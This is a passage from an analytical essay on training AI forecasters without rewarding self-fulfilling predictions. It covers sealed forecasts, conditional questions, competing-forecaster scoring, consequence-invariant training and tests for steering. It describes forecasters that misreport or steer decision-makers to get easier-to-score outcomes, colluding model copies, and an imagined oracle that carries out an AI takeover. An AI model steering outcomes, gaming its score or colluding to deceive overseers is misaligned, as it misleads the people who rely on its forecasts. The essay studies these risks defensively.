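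The original design gives published questions a reward of 0, but the developer should also drop them from the update. Both choices have the same effect in a group-relative update, since no rollout can beat the average if all of them get 0. But if the program compares rewards across questions, 0 is an excellent score, because the other rewards are negative Brier losses. The update would then reinforce whatever the published rollouts contained, which adds noise.

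### What sealing costs

Suppose a developer runs this procedure with *FutureWorld*'s figures: 500 questions a day, four rollouts per question, and 35.65% of questions lost because no answer is available the next evening.

| Share sealed | Questions published | Questions sealed | Sealed questions with an answer | Rollouts to train on | Days to match one day of full sealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
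| 10% | 450 | 50 | 32 | 129 | 10 |
| 25% | 375 | 125 | 80 | 322 | 4 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 161 | 644 | 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 500 | 322 | 1,287 | 1 |

If only 10% of questions were sealed, FutureWorld's eight days of training would take 80. Sampling more rollouts on each sealed question would make up for the lost text but not the lost outcomes, and 32 outcomes a day provide little evidence for teaching a model the difference between 70% and 80%. Users would also lose access to the sealed forecasts. They can do without one in ten forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, but a forecast about the next three months would stay sealed until those months had passed.

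A developer could also get sealed questions from those it never planned to publish forecasts on. FutureWorld leaves around 1,500 candidate questions unused each day, so a developer could publish forecasts on the chosen 500 and train on the rest. However, the split would no longer be random, which removes the basis for Christiano's argument that training cases and real cases look alike. FutureWorld also picks its 500 partly to avoid near-duplicates, so many of the unused questions will closely resemble a published one. Training on those would defeat the purpose of keeping the forecasts unread.

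Training on resolved questions meets this condition without sealing any forecasts, because the events are already over. The developer can train on every past question and publish every live forecast, as long as the live scores stay out of training. At 32 outcomes a day, collecting 45,000 live questions, the size of Mantic's November pool, would take almost four years. Sealed live questions therefore make more sense as a supplement than as the main source of training data. They can keep a model up to date or test it on questions whose answers could not have leaked.

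FutureWorld trains on all its questions, so it needs the equivalent of the table's last row. Its developers would have to guarantee that no person or program acts on any stored forecast between 20:00 and 20:30 the following day. The model's search queries also need attention because they go to an outside search service, although they are a very weak way of influencing an event. The update treats these queries as actions of the model, so it reinforces the ones that precede good scores. FutureWorld also runs a separate daily benchmark of up to 50 live questions. If a developer used the benchmark to decide which version of a model to keep, those answers would have to stay sealed as well.

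### How a seal fails

Sealing some rollouts on a question and publishing others does not work, because all of them are scored against the same outcome. If the developer publishes one of four rollouts on the bank and trains on the other three, the published forecast still affects the outcome used to score those three. A group-relative update therefore pushes the forecasts towards the self-consistent 75%, not the 40% that would be correct if nobody read a forecast. Choosing between whole versions of the model is worse, because each version's published forecasts change the outcomes used to score its sealed ones. The selection still favours a version that always forecasts 100%, even if it compares only forecasts that nobody read.

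Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first oracle's answer has been erased unread, because the first oracle may then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. For the same reason, a developer who retrains daily has to keep a three-month question sealed from every daily version.

A company can seal its own forecasts more easily than it can keep other companies from publishing theirs. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined several groups that each run a counterfactual oracle with its own random draws. When one group's answer is erased, the others' answers are still public, so the oracles learn from one another's influence. Suppose two companies forecast the bank's failure, and depositors react equally to either forecast. Each company trains on questions that it has sealed but the other has published. If one publishes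 40%, the other learns to forecast 54%, the first then learns to forecast 62.4%, and both end up near 75%. This is milder than an incentive to make the bank fail, because neither model gets credit for its own influence, but both are now predicting what happens after depositors have read a forecast. A shared random draw, which would seal the same questions at every company, would solve the problem if competitors could agree on one.

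Sealing the forecast also does not undo what an agent did with its tools while preparing it, so the developer still has to restrict those tools, ideally to reading sources that the agent cannot alter.

Staff may also see sealed forecasts, because they debug training runs by looking at rollouts, and a monitoring program may send them summaries automatically. Occasional leaks matter little if they are random. If 5% of the sealed bank forecasts reach depositors, the best-scoring forecast rises only from 40% to 40.4%, and if 20% do, it rises to 42.1%. Selective leaks are much worse. Suppose staff stay quiet about ordinary forecasts but always pass on a forecast of 100%. That forecast then has an expected loss of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for an honest 40% that stays sealed, so training again rewards raising the alarm.

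Some forecasts should be disclosed before they are scored. Anyone who opens a sealed file and finds a 95% chance of a flood tomorrow, for example, should warn the people at risk. But if the developer routinely releases such forecasts and drops them from training, the model is never penalized for false alarms, because its most alarming forecasts are not scored. It is better to exclude questions about floods before the model answers them, so that the exclusion depends on the question and not on the forecast.

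If the developer exempts floods, banks and other subjects people urgently want to know about, the sealed questions will be mostly about sport and tomorrow's temperatures. The model then gets no practice forecasting future events in the important subjects, and it could learn to infer from the subject whether anyone will read its answer. Past floods and bank failures can fill much of this gap, since a forecast can't change them and so doesn't need to be sealed.

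Sealing a forecast can also stop its question from resolving. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The forecaster learns something useful only if doctors still test the treatment when the forecast is hidden from them. If a hospital runs trials only on treatments that the forecaster recommends, a sealed forecast means there is no trial and no outcome to score.

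### Is careful credit assignment enough?

In an online discussion of self-fulfilling predictions, one participant suggested that developers can avoid the problem entirely by training only on predictions that they don't look at until the events resolve. If they read a prediction, act on it and then train on whether it came true, they encourage self-fulfilling prophecies.

Another participant replied that a superintelligent model could deduce that self-fulfilling prophecies exist, even if it had never encountered one in training. The participant described an oracle that has to predict how a text continues. The oracle considers the possibility that a hostile AI has already taken over, studied the oracle's weights and filled the solar system with text designed to corrupt it. That text would then be the most likely continuation, so the oracle writes it, is corrupted by reading it, and carries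 out the takeover it had predicted. The response was that this seemed far-fetched, and that anyone worried about AI agents should be glad to have this worry instead.

The suggestion is right about what training rewards, provided that the developer seals whole questions and controls the tools. The reply doesn't contradict this, since it is about what a trained model might do anyway. It applies only to a model that is far more capable than current forecasters and takes a very strange hypothesis seriously enough to act on it.

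Less exotic versions of the worry deserve more weight. Wei Dai lists several problems that the counterfactual design leaves open. One, which Arun also raised, is that a model may answer to please whoever it expects to control its rewards. Training may also produce a model that pursues something other than its score on the current question. Commenters on the post discussed models that also pursue their scores on future questions. They agreed that some training methods, such as keeping whichever models survive many rounds, would directly favour such models, but disagreed about whether ordinary gradient training could produce one by accident. Sealing the forecasts can't settle that question, so a developer still has to test how the trained model behaves when people read its forecasts.

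### The wrong world

Even with a perfect seal, the published forecasts can mislead the people who read them. The model has learned that the bank's chance of failure is 40% when nobody publishes a forecast. The developer publishes 40%, depositors react, and the chance becomes 54%. Of 100 such banks, 54 fail, and readers reasonably conclude that the forecaster is too optimistic. If the developer publishes 54% instead, the chance rises to 62.4%.

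Heitzig argues that the premise of the counterfactual question is plainly false for anyone who has read the answer. The founder who asks about her startup already knows that she will hear the reply. She wants to know what will happen in the world where she has heard it, so the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world".

How much this matters depends on the question. If readers don't react to a forecast, publishing it doesn't change the outcome. Even when they do react, people sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A government deciding whether to evacuate a valley needs to know how many people would drown without a warning, and it hopes that acting on the forecast will make it wrong. As Holtman puts it, people who ask about future risks want predictions that negate themselves. But depositors deciding whether to leave money in the bank need to know the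 risk once the forecast is public, so the 40% figure misleads them. At the least, the developer should label it as an estimate of the risk before publication.

Because chance alone decides which questions stay sealed, the difference between the outcomes of sealed and published questions estimates the effect of publishing, which helps show how misleading a published forecast is. In the bank example, the failure rate would be 40% in one group and 54% in the other. The developer can report that difference to readers without using it in training.

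Bengio and colleagues want the forecaster to predict the actual world, where people can read its forecasts. Their system would estimate what happens if it publishes each possible forecast, such as 40% or 75%. If several forecasts would be accurate once published, software outside the model chooses between them using criteria that people have written and can audit, such as preferring the safer one. If none would be accurate, the software can pick the one that comes closest.

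In the example of a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run would be accurate at 10%, 60% or 90%, a rule that selects the safest of these forecasts would choose 10%. Most depositors would be grateful, but they would also have reason to wonder whether the forecaster was trying to inform them or calm them.

### An answer that leaves nothing to choose

Heitzig proposes letting the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The founder's oracle would then not have to choose among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, each of which becomes correct if announced.

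The set can't be just any set. One might require only that the resulting probability falls somewhere inside the announced set. But {0.1} and {0.9} both pass that test, which brings back the choice, and so does the useless answer "between 0 and 1". Heitzig therefore sets a stricter condition. Readers may narrow the set down however they like and act on the narrower version. The set must contain every probability that could result from their doing so, and no others. If *C* is the announced set and *f*(*C*′) is the probability that results when people act on a narrower set *C*′, the condition is

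*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

Several sets may satisfy this, but there is always a smallest one, and the oracle must report it. The proof uses a theorem by Knaster and Tarski, which applies because enlarging a set never removes any of the ways to narrow it. Unlike the argument with the pencil and the square, the proof works even if the reaction is not continuous.

The smallest set can be built step by step, starting with the probability that results if the oracle stays silent. The next step adds the probability that results from announcing that figure. Later steps add the results of announcing any combination of the figures collected so far, until nothing new appears. This may take infinitely many steps, but rounding the answers, say to two decimal places, makes the process finite.

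For many yes-or-no questions the result is simple. Suppose the oracle reports only intervals, a higher forecast never lowers the probability, the reaction has no jumps, and announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual values would provoke. Heitzig proves that the oracle's interval then runs from the probability if nobody reads the forecast to the self-consistent forecast that people would reach by repeatedly correcting the figure. For the bank, the corrections run 40%, 54%, 62.4%, 67.4% and so on towards 75%, so the oracle would report "40% to 75%". If depositors reacted less and the corrections stopped at 42%, it would report "40% to 42%", and if they didn't react at all, just "40%". The width of the interval shows how far the forecast itself could move the outcome.

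The startup example shows what can go wrong. Heitzig assumes that the founder's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle says nothing, and that vague answers unsettle her, which pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. The smallest set is then the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus a few isolated points above it, including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40, which is an awkward answer to give anyone. It also leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because corrections that start from 0.4 lead down to 0.1 and never reach the optimistic answers, so a founder who heard it would not learn that a confident forecast could have come true.

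A variant of the rule includes every self-consistent forecast and gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.90. This treats the optimistic and pessimistic futures alike, but the interval is too wide to be very informative, and a founder who hears it ends up with about a 0.41 chance of success. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. Either one would stop the oracle from choosing case by case, but somebody still has to choose the rule, and that choice determines whether the founder hears that success is unlikely or that her chance could be almost anything.

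The proposal also needs a good estimate of how people would react to every possible announcement, including those the oracle never makes. We can observe an outcome only for the announcement it does make, and Heitzig lists this problem among the open questions. The paper contains theorems and a worked example, but no trained model.

Its training plan would use one network to predict what follows from each possible announcement, and a separate search would use those predictions to find the set to publish. The network's score must not reward it for which set the search chooses. Ordinary supervised training can meet this condition, but a policy-gradient method may not if a rollout's own estimates determine what the developer publishes. A model can safely learn the 40% end of the bank's interval from sealed or resolved questions. The 75% end depends on how depositors react to forecasts, which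 a developer can observe only by publishing some.

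## Conditional questions, competing forecasters and training without outcome rewards

A doctor or minister who asks for a forecast needs to read it before the event, so it can't be sealed. The developer can instead change the question, the score or the training data. The developer can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, so that readers' reactions no longer make the answer wrong, or score several forecasters against each other, so that none of them gains when an outcome becomes more certain. The developer can also train only on a fixed record of the past and never reward a forecast for what followed its publication.

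### One answer for each response

In Boeken and colleagues' simplified epidemic, no single forecast can be right, because the government always reacts in a way that makes it wrong. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives a similar example with less extreme probabilities. An event has an 80% chance if officials do nothing and a 25% chance if they intervene, and they intervene whenever the forecast is above 50%. Neither 80% nor 25% would be right once published.

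A forecaster can avoid this problem by reporting both numbers, 80% without the intervention and 25% with it. Officials can act on this conditional forecast without making it wrong. In the epidemic example, the correct conditional forecast is many Covid cases without social distancing and few with it. If the government reads this and imposes distancing, there are few cases, as forecast. Climate scientists already work this way when they project temperatures for several emissions scenarios.

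Conditioning helps only if the forecast affects the outcome through the response and in no other way. Write *F* for the published forecast, *A* for the response and *Y* for the outcome. The condition is

P(*Y* | *A*, *F*) = P(*Y* | *A*),

so once the response is fixed, the published forecast makes no further difference. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant. It is enough that the forecast has no other path to the outcome and that no hidden cause affects both the response and the outcome. They also prove a converse. If the condition fails in the causal diagram, and the diagram is all that anyone knows, there is always some world consistent with it in which every conditional forecast is wrong.

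The bank from earlier sections easily fails this test. A developer might ask for the chance of failure if depositors withdraw less than 5% of their money, and if they withdraw more than 20%. But the forecast may also affect the chance of failure by frightening the bank's lenders, however much depositors withdraw. Hidden causes are a subtler problem. Heavy withdrawals after a reassuring forecast suggest that depositors have heard something bad about the bank's loans, while the same withdrawals after an alarming forecast may only reflect fear. The chance of failure given heavy withdrawals therefore still depends on the published forecast. Boeken and colleagues accept that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. It is easiest to defend when one person or institution chooses from a short list of options and has little information that the forecaster lacks.

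The list of responses also has to be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without specifying the dish. A forecast that they won't enjoy the meal could lead them to order something cheap, which they then don't enjoy. Similarly, Mantic's forecasts of company revenue cover 50 political and economic scenarios, but a scenario such as a new tariff doesn't specify how investors respond to the forecast itself.

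### How a single forecaster can steer the choice

A forecaster that can no longer influence the outcome of a given response may still influence which response people choose. Othman and Sandholm pointed this out in 2010, with an example that Hudson uses, as do Boeken and colleagues. A decision-maker wants a particular outcome, which has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2, and takes whichever action has the higher forecast.

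| Forecast for action 1 | Forecast for action 2 | Action taken | Expected log score | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | 1 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | 2 | −0.56 | 0.19 |

The false report scores better on both measures, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. Nobody takes action 1, so the 20% forecast is never tested, and the forecast for action 2 looks perfectly calibrated. The decision-maker has a 25% chance of getting what they wanted, instead of the 50% chance they would have had with action 1.

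Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can make honesty optimal for a single forecaster when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Developers prefer symmetric rules because these rules don't require them to specify how good or bad each outcome is.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit where some patients have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. The hospital gives extra care to anyone whose forecast risk is above 70%. If it asks for a single number, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care. Asking for conditional forecasts doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. An honest forecaster reports 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital provides the care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.16.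 A forecaster that reports 90% without care and 95% with it persuades the hospital to withhold care, which lowers the expected loss to 0.09.

If people choose between actions in a less straightforward way, the forecaster may even gain by misreporting the chance for the action they take. In one of Boeken and colleagues' examples, the true chances are again 50% and 25%. Reporting them leads people to take the action with the 50% chance, whose outcome is harder to predict, and the loss is 0.25. Reporting 40% for both leads people to take the other action and lowers the loss to 0.21, even though the forecast for that action is 15 points too high. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee correct conditional forecasts when nothing restricts how people turn forecasts into actions.

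### Fixes that keep a single forecaster

A decision-maker can make every forecast testable by sometimes acting at random. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that decision markets, in which experts bet on the consequences of different choices, need such randomness because forecasts about actions not taken can't be scored. The scores also need reweighting. Suppose the hospital withholds extra care from a random 1% of patients, whatever the forecast. It scores the "without care" forecast only for those patients, but multiplies each score by 100. Each forecast then counts in full on average, and the forecaster gains nothing by changing which action is more common.

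The method requires the hospital to withhold care from people who need it. Among 10,000 of these patients, 100 would go without care, leading to about 70 additional deaths. A smaller probability would harm fewer people, but Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. The method is better suited to choosing between two advertisements than between treatments.

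The decision-maker could also reward the forecaster for good results. If a surviving patient is worth 1 point, recommending care earns 0.8 on average and recommending against it earns 0.1. This removes the incentive to steer the hospital towards the worse choice, but it doesn't require accurate probabilities, since any forecast that leads to the right choice earns the same. Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy bonus. If the bonus is smaller than the gap in value between any two actions, here 0.7, the forecaster can't increase its total reward by steering towards a worse action whose outcome is easier to predict.

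This works when the decision-maker can state in advance what they value. But it rewards the forecaster for changing the world, which is odd because that is the behavior it is meant to address. Hudson warns that it can fail if outcomes change what the decision-maker values or their ability to report it. For example, a system rewarded for reported satisfaction could gain by influencing the reports.

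Another remedy from Boeken and colleagues removes the reward for certainty directly. They propose estimating the accuracy term of the expected Brier loss and scoring the forecaster on that alone. Suppose a developer publishes the same forecast *p* for *n* similar banks and a share *r* of them fail. The estimate is

(*r* − *p*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

The second part corrects for luck, since *r* would differ somewhat from the true chance even if the forecast were perfect. On average the formula equals the accuracy term, (*p* − *f*(*p*))². For the weak bank in the earlier example, the expected loss is now 0.01 for a forecast of 100% and 0 for the self-consistent forecast of 75%. Under the ordinary Brier loss, the 100% forecast had the lower expected loss, 0.10 compared with 0.1875.

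The formula needs at least two outcomes for the same forecast, and the banks must fail independently. A panic that spreads from bank to bank would break that assumption. The formula also gives no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast over another, or to be honest about an action nobody takes. In the intensive care example, the honest report and the one that leads the hospital not to provide care both have an expected loss of 0.

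### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson uses competition to get honest answers. Several forecasters answer the same conditional questions, the decision-maker acts, and each forecaster's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others:

*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ) − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ *s*(*p*ⱼ).

Here *s* is an ordinary proper score, such as the negative Brier loss, for the forecast about the action taken. The rewards sum to zero. If the hospital withholds care, the outcome becomes easier to predict, and the losses of two equally accurate forecasters both fall from 0.16 to 0.09. Neither forecaster gains, because the difference between their losses is still zero.

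Removing the gain from steering isn't enough, because two forecasters could still tell the same lie and both score zero. So Hudson also specifies how the decision-maker should choose. In the simplest version, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option with the lower forecast mortality.

Suppose both forecasters report 90% mortality without extra care and 95% with it. The hospital withholds care and each forecaster's reward is zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20% with care, the optimistic hospital provides the care. The honest forecaster's expected loss is then 0.16 and its rival's is 0.72. This lead of 0.56 gives each forecaster a reason to switch to the true figure.

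Exaggeration fails too. If one forecaster reports only 10% mortality without care, the hospital believes it and withholds the care. A rival that reports the true 90% can't change that decision, but it outscores the first forecaster by 0.64 once the outcomes are known. The first forecaster could have avoided falling behind by also reporting 90%.

The general proof follows the same steps. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. With two forecasters, each can secure a reward of zero by copying the other, and the rewards sum to zero, so in equilibrium both expect zero. But if a forecaster exaggerates an option's benefits beyond those of the best one available, or understates the best option, another forecaster can earn more than zero by telling the truth, so neither situation is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, therefore, the decision-maker takes the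 best action and all forecasters report honestly about it.

The guarantee is weaker for actions that nobody takes. A forecaster is not penalized for small lies about them, although a large lie gives a rival a reason to get that action chosen and expose the lie. Hudson describes a decision rule that makes honesty about every action strictly optimal by always taking an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. The rule requires forecasters to know the exact probabilities, because even slight noise would make them disagree about everything and leave the choice essentially random. Choosing at random among the acceptable actions is safer because it rewards honesty about those actions without ever requiring the decision-maker to take a terrible one.

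A decision-maker may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters, under a standard assumption about preferences. With three or more, a bad equilibrium can persist because no single forecaster can move the average far enough. An earlier version of the paper, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), shows that this problem disappears if groups of forecasters can change their reports together, because all but one of them can then expose the one still misreporting.

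The decision-maker can also handle a long list of actions by splitting it in half, asking which half leads to better results, and repeating with the better half. A thousand actions take about ten rounds, so it is practical to list individual dishes instead of restaurants.

### Is any other scoring rule good enough?

Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that gives this guarantee whatever the decision-maker prefers must consist of the forecaster's own proper score minus the average of the others', plus at most a term that the forecaster can't affect. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

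One common training method already comes close, though. A group-relative update subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and the average includes that rollout. If all *G* rollouts in a group answer the same conditional questions, and the program scores them all on the one action taken, the result is (*G* − 1)/*G* times Hudson's reward. That factor is no longer constant if the update also divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

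In the earlier calculation for unconditional forecasts, a published rollout could score higher than its siblings by moving the outcome away from their forecasts. Conditional questions also prevent this if they are forecast-invariant. Publishing one rollout can then change the action but not the probabilities of the outcomes given that action, and every sibling has already forecast those probabilities.

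If a developer has to publish a single unconditional number, it can let a rival forecaster read that number before answering. After reading a forecast of *p* for the weak bank, a well-informed rival reports *f*(*p*). The publisher's expected reward relative to the rival is −(*p* − *f*(*p*))². This is −0.01 for publishing 100% and zero for publishing 75%, so the publisher does best with the self-consistent forecast. The rival's answer replaces the estimate in Boeken and colleagues' formula, without requiring many similar banks. But that answer must stay hidden until the question resolves, and the rival has to know how depositors react. Where several forecasts are self-consistent, each gives the publisher an expected reward of zero, so the score doesn't determine which one depositors read.

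### Training and untraining a forecaster that steers

Hudson tested the rule on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A second network with random, fixed parameters set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences read the forecasts and chose among the actions, usually favouring those that looked best. To make steering as easy as possible to learn, each training update included the effect that changing a forecast would have on the decision-maker's choice.

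Without Hudson's rule, the networks learned to steer the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results, which made them the most accurate of all on the actions it took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because the worse a network's forecast for an action became, the more the network gained by keeping the decision-maker away from that action. With Hudson's rule, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision-maker's results kept getting better.

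Hudson implemented the rule in two ways. In the exact version, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other version, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, produced two slightly different forecasts that competed with each other.

A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer and compared three ways to remove that behavior. Two were the versions of Hudson's rule. The third kept the ordinary score but ignored the forecast's effect on the decision-maker's choice, which Hudson likens to training only on historical data.

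| Training after the network had learned to steer | Effect on steering | Decision-maker's results |
|---|---|---|
| Historical data only | Reduced it | Improved |
| Competition with an identical copy | Reduced it about as fast as historical data | About the same as with historical data |
| Competition between two different forecasts | Reduced it fastest and furthest | Best |

Hudson plots the speeds but doesn't give the numbers. Two different forecasts had a statistically significant advantage over historical data, but their advantage over the identical copy was not significant.

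The first two methods match because, under Hudson's rule, a forecaster benefits from making an action more likely in proportion to its lead over its rival on that action. If the rival is an identical copy, that lead is zero, so the forecaster's only incentive is to be accurate, just as in training on past events. When the two forecasts differ, the more accurate forecaster gains if the decision-maker takes the action where it leads. Hudson suspects that this gets the decision-maker to take neglected actions again, so that the forecasts for them are corrected. The 2024 version of the paper gives a different guess, that training had covered a wider range of actions. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

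Training on historical data alone reduced steering, even though it never penalizes steering, which is encouraging for developers. The results also held when Hudson changed the decision rule, used the Brier score or added more competitors. But the networks were tiny and could exert influence only through the probabilities they gave. A language model can also write an alarming explanation, and nobody has shown that steering would fade at the same rate in one.

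### Unequal information and colluding copies

Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, it can again benefit from steering the decision. Suppose the hospital averages two forecasts, and an uninformed rival answers 50% to everything, which gives it an expected Brier loss of 0.25 in every case. If the informed forecaster reports honestly, the hospital provides extra care, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.09 lower than its rival's. If it instead reports 95% mortality with care, rather than the true 20%, the averages become 72.5% with care and 70% without. The hospital then withholds care, and the informed forecaster's advantage grows to 0.16.

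An ignorant rival offers no protection, because subtracting a constant leaves the original incentive in place. The developer needs rivals of similar ability with access to the same evidence. Agents that do their own research may not meet this requirement, since four rollouts of the same model may read different articles. Giving them all the same evidence before they forecast would help. Hudson's experiment with dropout suggests that small differences are harmless, but it didn't test large ones.

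Copies of one model satisfy the assumption most easily, but they could also collude. Two copies that always give the same answer each get a reward of zero, whether or not they tell the truth. The rule deters a shared lie only because each copy could gain by defecting. A copy has that incentive if it treats its rival's answer as fixed, but if it expects its rival to match whatever it reports, it expects zero from every answer and the score gives it no reason to be accurate. If the copies also shared some aim of their own, such as keeping a particular policy in place, they could pursue it without lowering their reward.

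Ordinary training doesn't involve this kind of reasoning. It compares sampled rollouts and reinforces the better one, so it favors a rollout that defects with an accurate forecast even if no copy planned to defect. Collusion is a concern for capable models that understand how the developer scores them and deliberately coordinate. Adding a forecaster from a different developer would make coordination harder, but the forecasters might then have less equal information.

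Like group comparison, competition also gives no protection against a forecaster that can use tools to make its own forecast come true.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues want to avoid rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its published answers, and the rule described earlier covers predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones. The predictor in their Scientist AI proposal learns from a fixed dataset of statements, each marked either as an observed fact or as a claim that a particular person made. Training pushes its answers towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from a broad starting assumption and those data.

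The predictor can still learn about consequences under this rule. Training can penalize the predictor for misjudging how depositors would react to a published forecast of 75%, as long as it doesn't reward or penalize the predictor for the reaction itself. The researchers suggest building small artificial situations in which forecasts change outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset to teach the predictor the effects of publishing a forecast.

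They also give a mathematical version, consequence-invariance. Some ways of relabelling possible futures leave the past unchanged and every future as likely as before. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor the same as its counterpart under any such relabelling, so it can't favour one future over an equally likely one.

Their example is a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast affects the odds, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting 75% whenever it is lower and 25% whenever it is higher, and its forecasts would always be correct. Accuracy alone therefore can't rule out steering. But swapping left and right gives an equally likely set of futures, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls the number towards 5 on one side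 must pull it equally towards −5 on the other, which rules out steering it to 5.

The protection is incomplete, as the paper acknowledges. The definition doesn't rule out steering the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. It also doesn't help when the relevant futures aren't equally likely to begin with. A bank's failure and its survival rarely are, so the symmetry may give depositors little direct protection.

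### What the safety bound covers

A predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this at any point in training:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

They sort predictors into bands by training loss. A predictor is "dangerous" if it would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit, even behind a filter that withholds answers it classifies as risky. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when training begins from random parameters, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the bound would be one in a million.

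The inequality follows by simple algebra if *C* is finite, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. The researchers argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and has to misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error independently, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers offer this only as an illustration and don't assume independence. *C* is plausibly small because nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors, but the researchers haven't proved that it is, and they say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

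The argument doesn't cover harm from a single mistaken prediction, which matters a great deal here because one alarming number could start a run on a weak bank without any coordination. The bound also doesn't cover misuse, ordinary errors from a lack of data, deliberately slanted datasets, or several predictors that influence one another. It assumes that an ideal predictor behind the filter would be safe. The paper doesn't report a trained Scientist AI, so it has no experimental results to compare with the theory.

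### Would training on past questions qualify?

Live outcome rewards on published forecasts clearly violate the prohibition, because the reward depends on an outcome that the forecast may have helped to cause. Comparing rollouts or competing forecasters cancels much of the benefit of steering, but it also violates the prohibition because the reward still uses the consequences of publication. Even a well-meant penalty for causing panics would violate it. The prohibition is stricter than necessary to remove the incentive to steer, as Hudson's rule shows, but developers don't have to work out whether every effect cancels.

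Training on resolved questions comes much closer, provided that the developer also uses past questions, rather than a live leaderboard, to choose between saved versions of the model. If an earlier model's published forecasts may have influenced the outcomes, the same precautions apply as in sealed training.

Even if its forecast training meets the ban on consequence-based rewards, a language model still differs from the researchers' predictor. The researchers don't start from a pretrained language model, because imitating human text may teach a system to imitate human goals. Many chat models have also been trained on human approval, which rewards answers for their effect on people. Later forecast training doesn't erase the effects of these earlier stages. It is also unclear whether a group-relative update meets the mathematical condition, which concerns how training on past questions changes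 answers about the future. The researchers say the condition is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

Past questions work well for training conditional forecasts. Othman and Sandholm's forecaster gains by changing which action people take, but in a past case people have already acted. A single model trained on past cases therefore has no incentive to misreport, even without a competing forecaster or random choices in the future.

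Past actions weren't chosen at random. If doctors gave extra care mainly to the sickest patients, the records may show more deaths with that care than without it. A model can predict those records accurately and still give a hospital bad advice about whom to treat. Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign treatment by chance. Without trials, the model needs information about everything that influenced the original decisions, and archived news is unlikely to include all of that.

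### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Data it needs | What the reader gets | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional questions, live, with one forecaster | Outcomes after each response, with some responses chosen at random | The chance of the event under each listed response | Effects that bypass the listed responses; steering the choice if it isn't random |
| Conditional questions, live, with competing forecasters | One shared outcome per question, and rivals with the same information | The same, with the strongest guarantee for the chosen response | Effects that bypass the listed responses; unequal information; collusion; tools |
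| Fixed past data and no reward for consequences | A large dated record, including how people reacted to earlier forecasts | An estimate of what will happen, including after publication if the record covers it | Steering that arises without a reward; single harmful forecasts; poor rules for choosing what to publish |

A hospital with good trial data could train on past cases and publish a forecast for each treatment, without using live rewards. A government facing a new decision has no such record, but it might get more from competing forecasters, provided that they all see the same evidence and the government can list its options. Neither method works well for the bank. Its thousands of depositors don't choose from a list of options, and few past banks have had an influential forecaster publish their chance of failure, so there is little data for predicting how depositors would react to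 the next forecast.

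## Testing whether a trained forecaster steers outcomes

A model trained only on past questions has never earned reward by influencing an event. It might still steer events once people read its forecasts, because its training never covered that situation. A developer therefore has to test the trained model as well as check the reward. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a language model trained with outcome rewards, though researchers have tested much simpler systems and proposed tests for language models.

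### Four ways steering could arise

Hudson lists four ways a model could come to steer outcomes without anyone intending to train it on the effects of its forecasts.

The model may search over possible answers, estimate how each would score, and give the one with the highest estimated score. Developers could build in this search, or the model could learn it. On past questions the search leads to the honest forecast, but on a live question about the weak bank it would lead to a forecast of 100%.

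Selection among models can also favour steering, for example when a developer keeps the version with the best live record or when customers move to the company with the most accurate forecasts.

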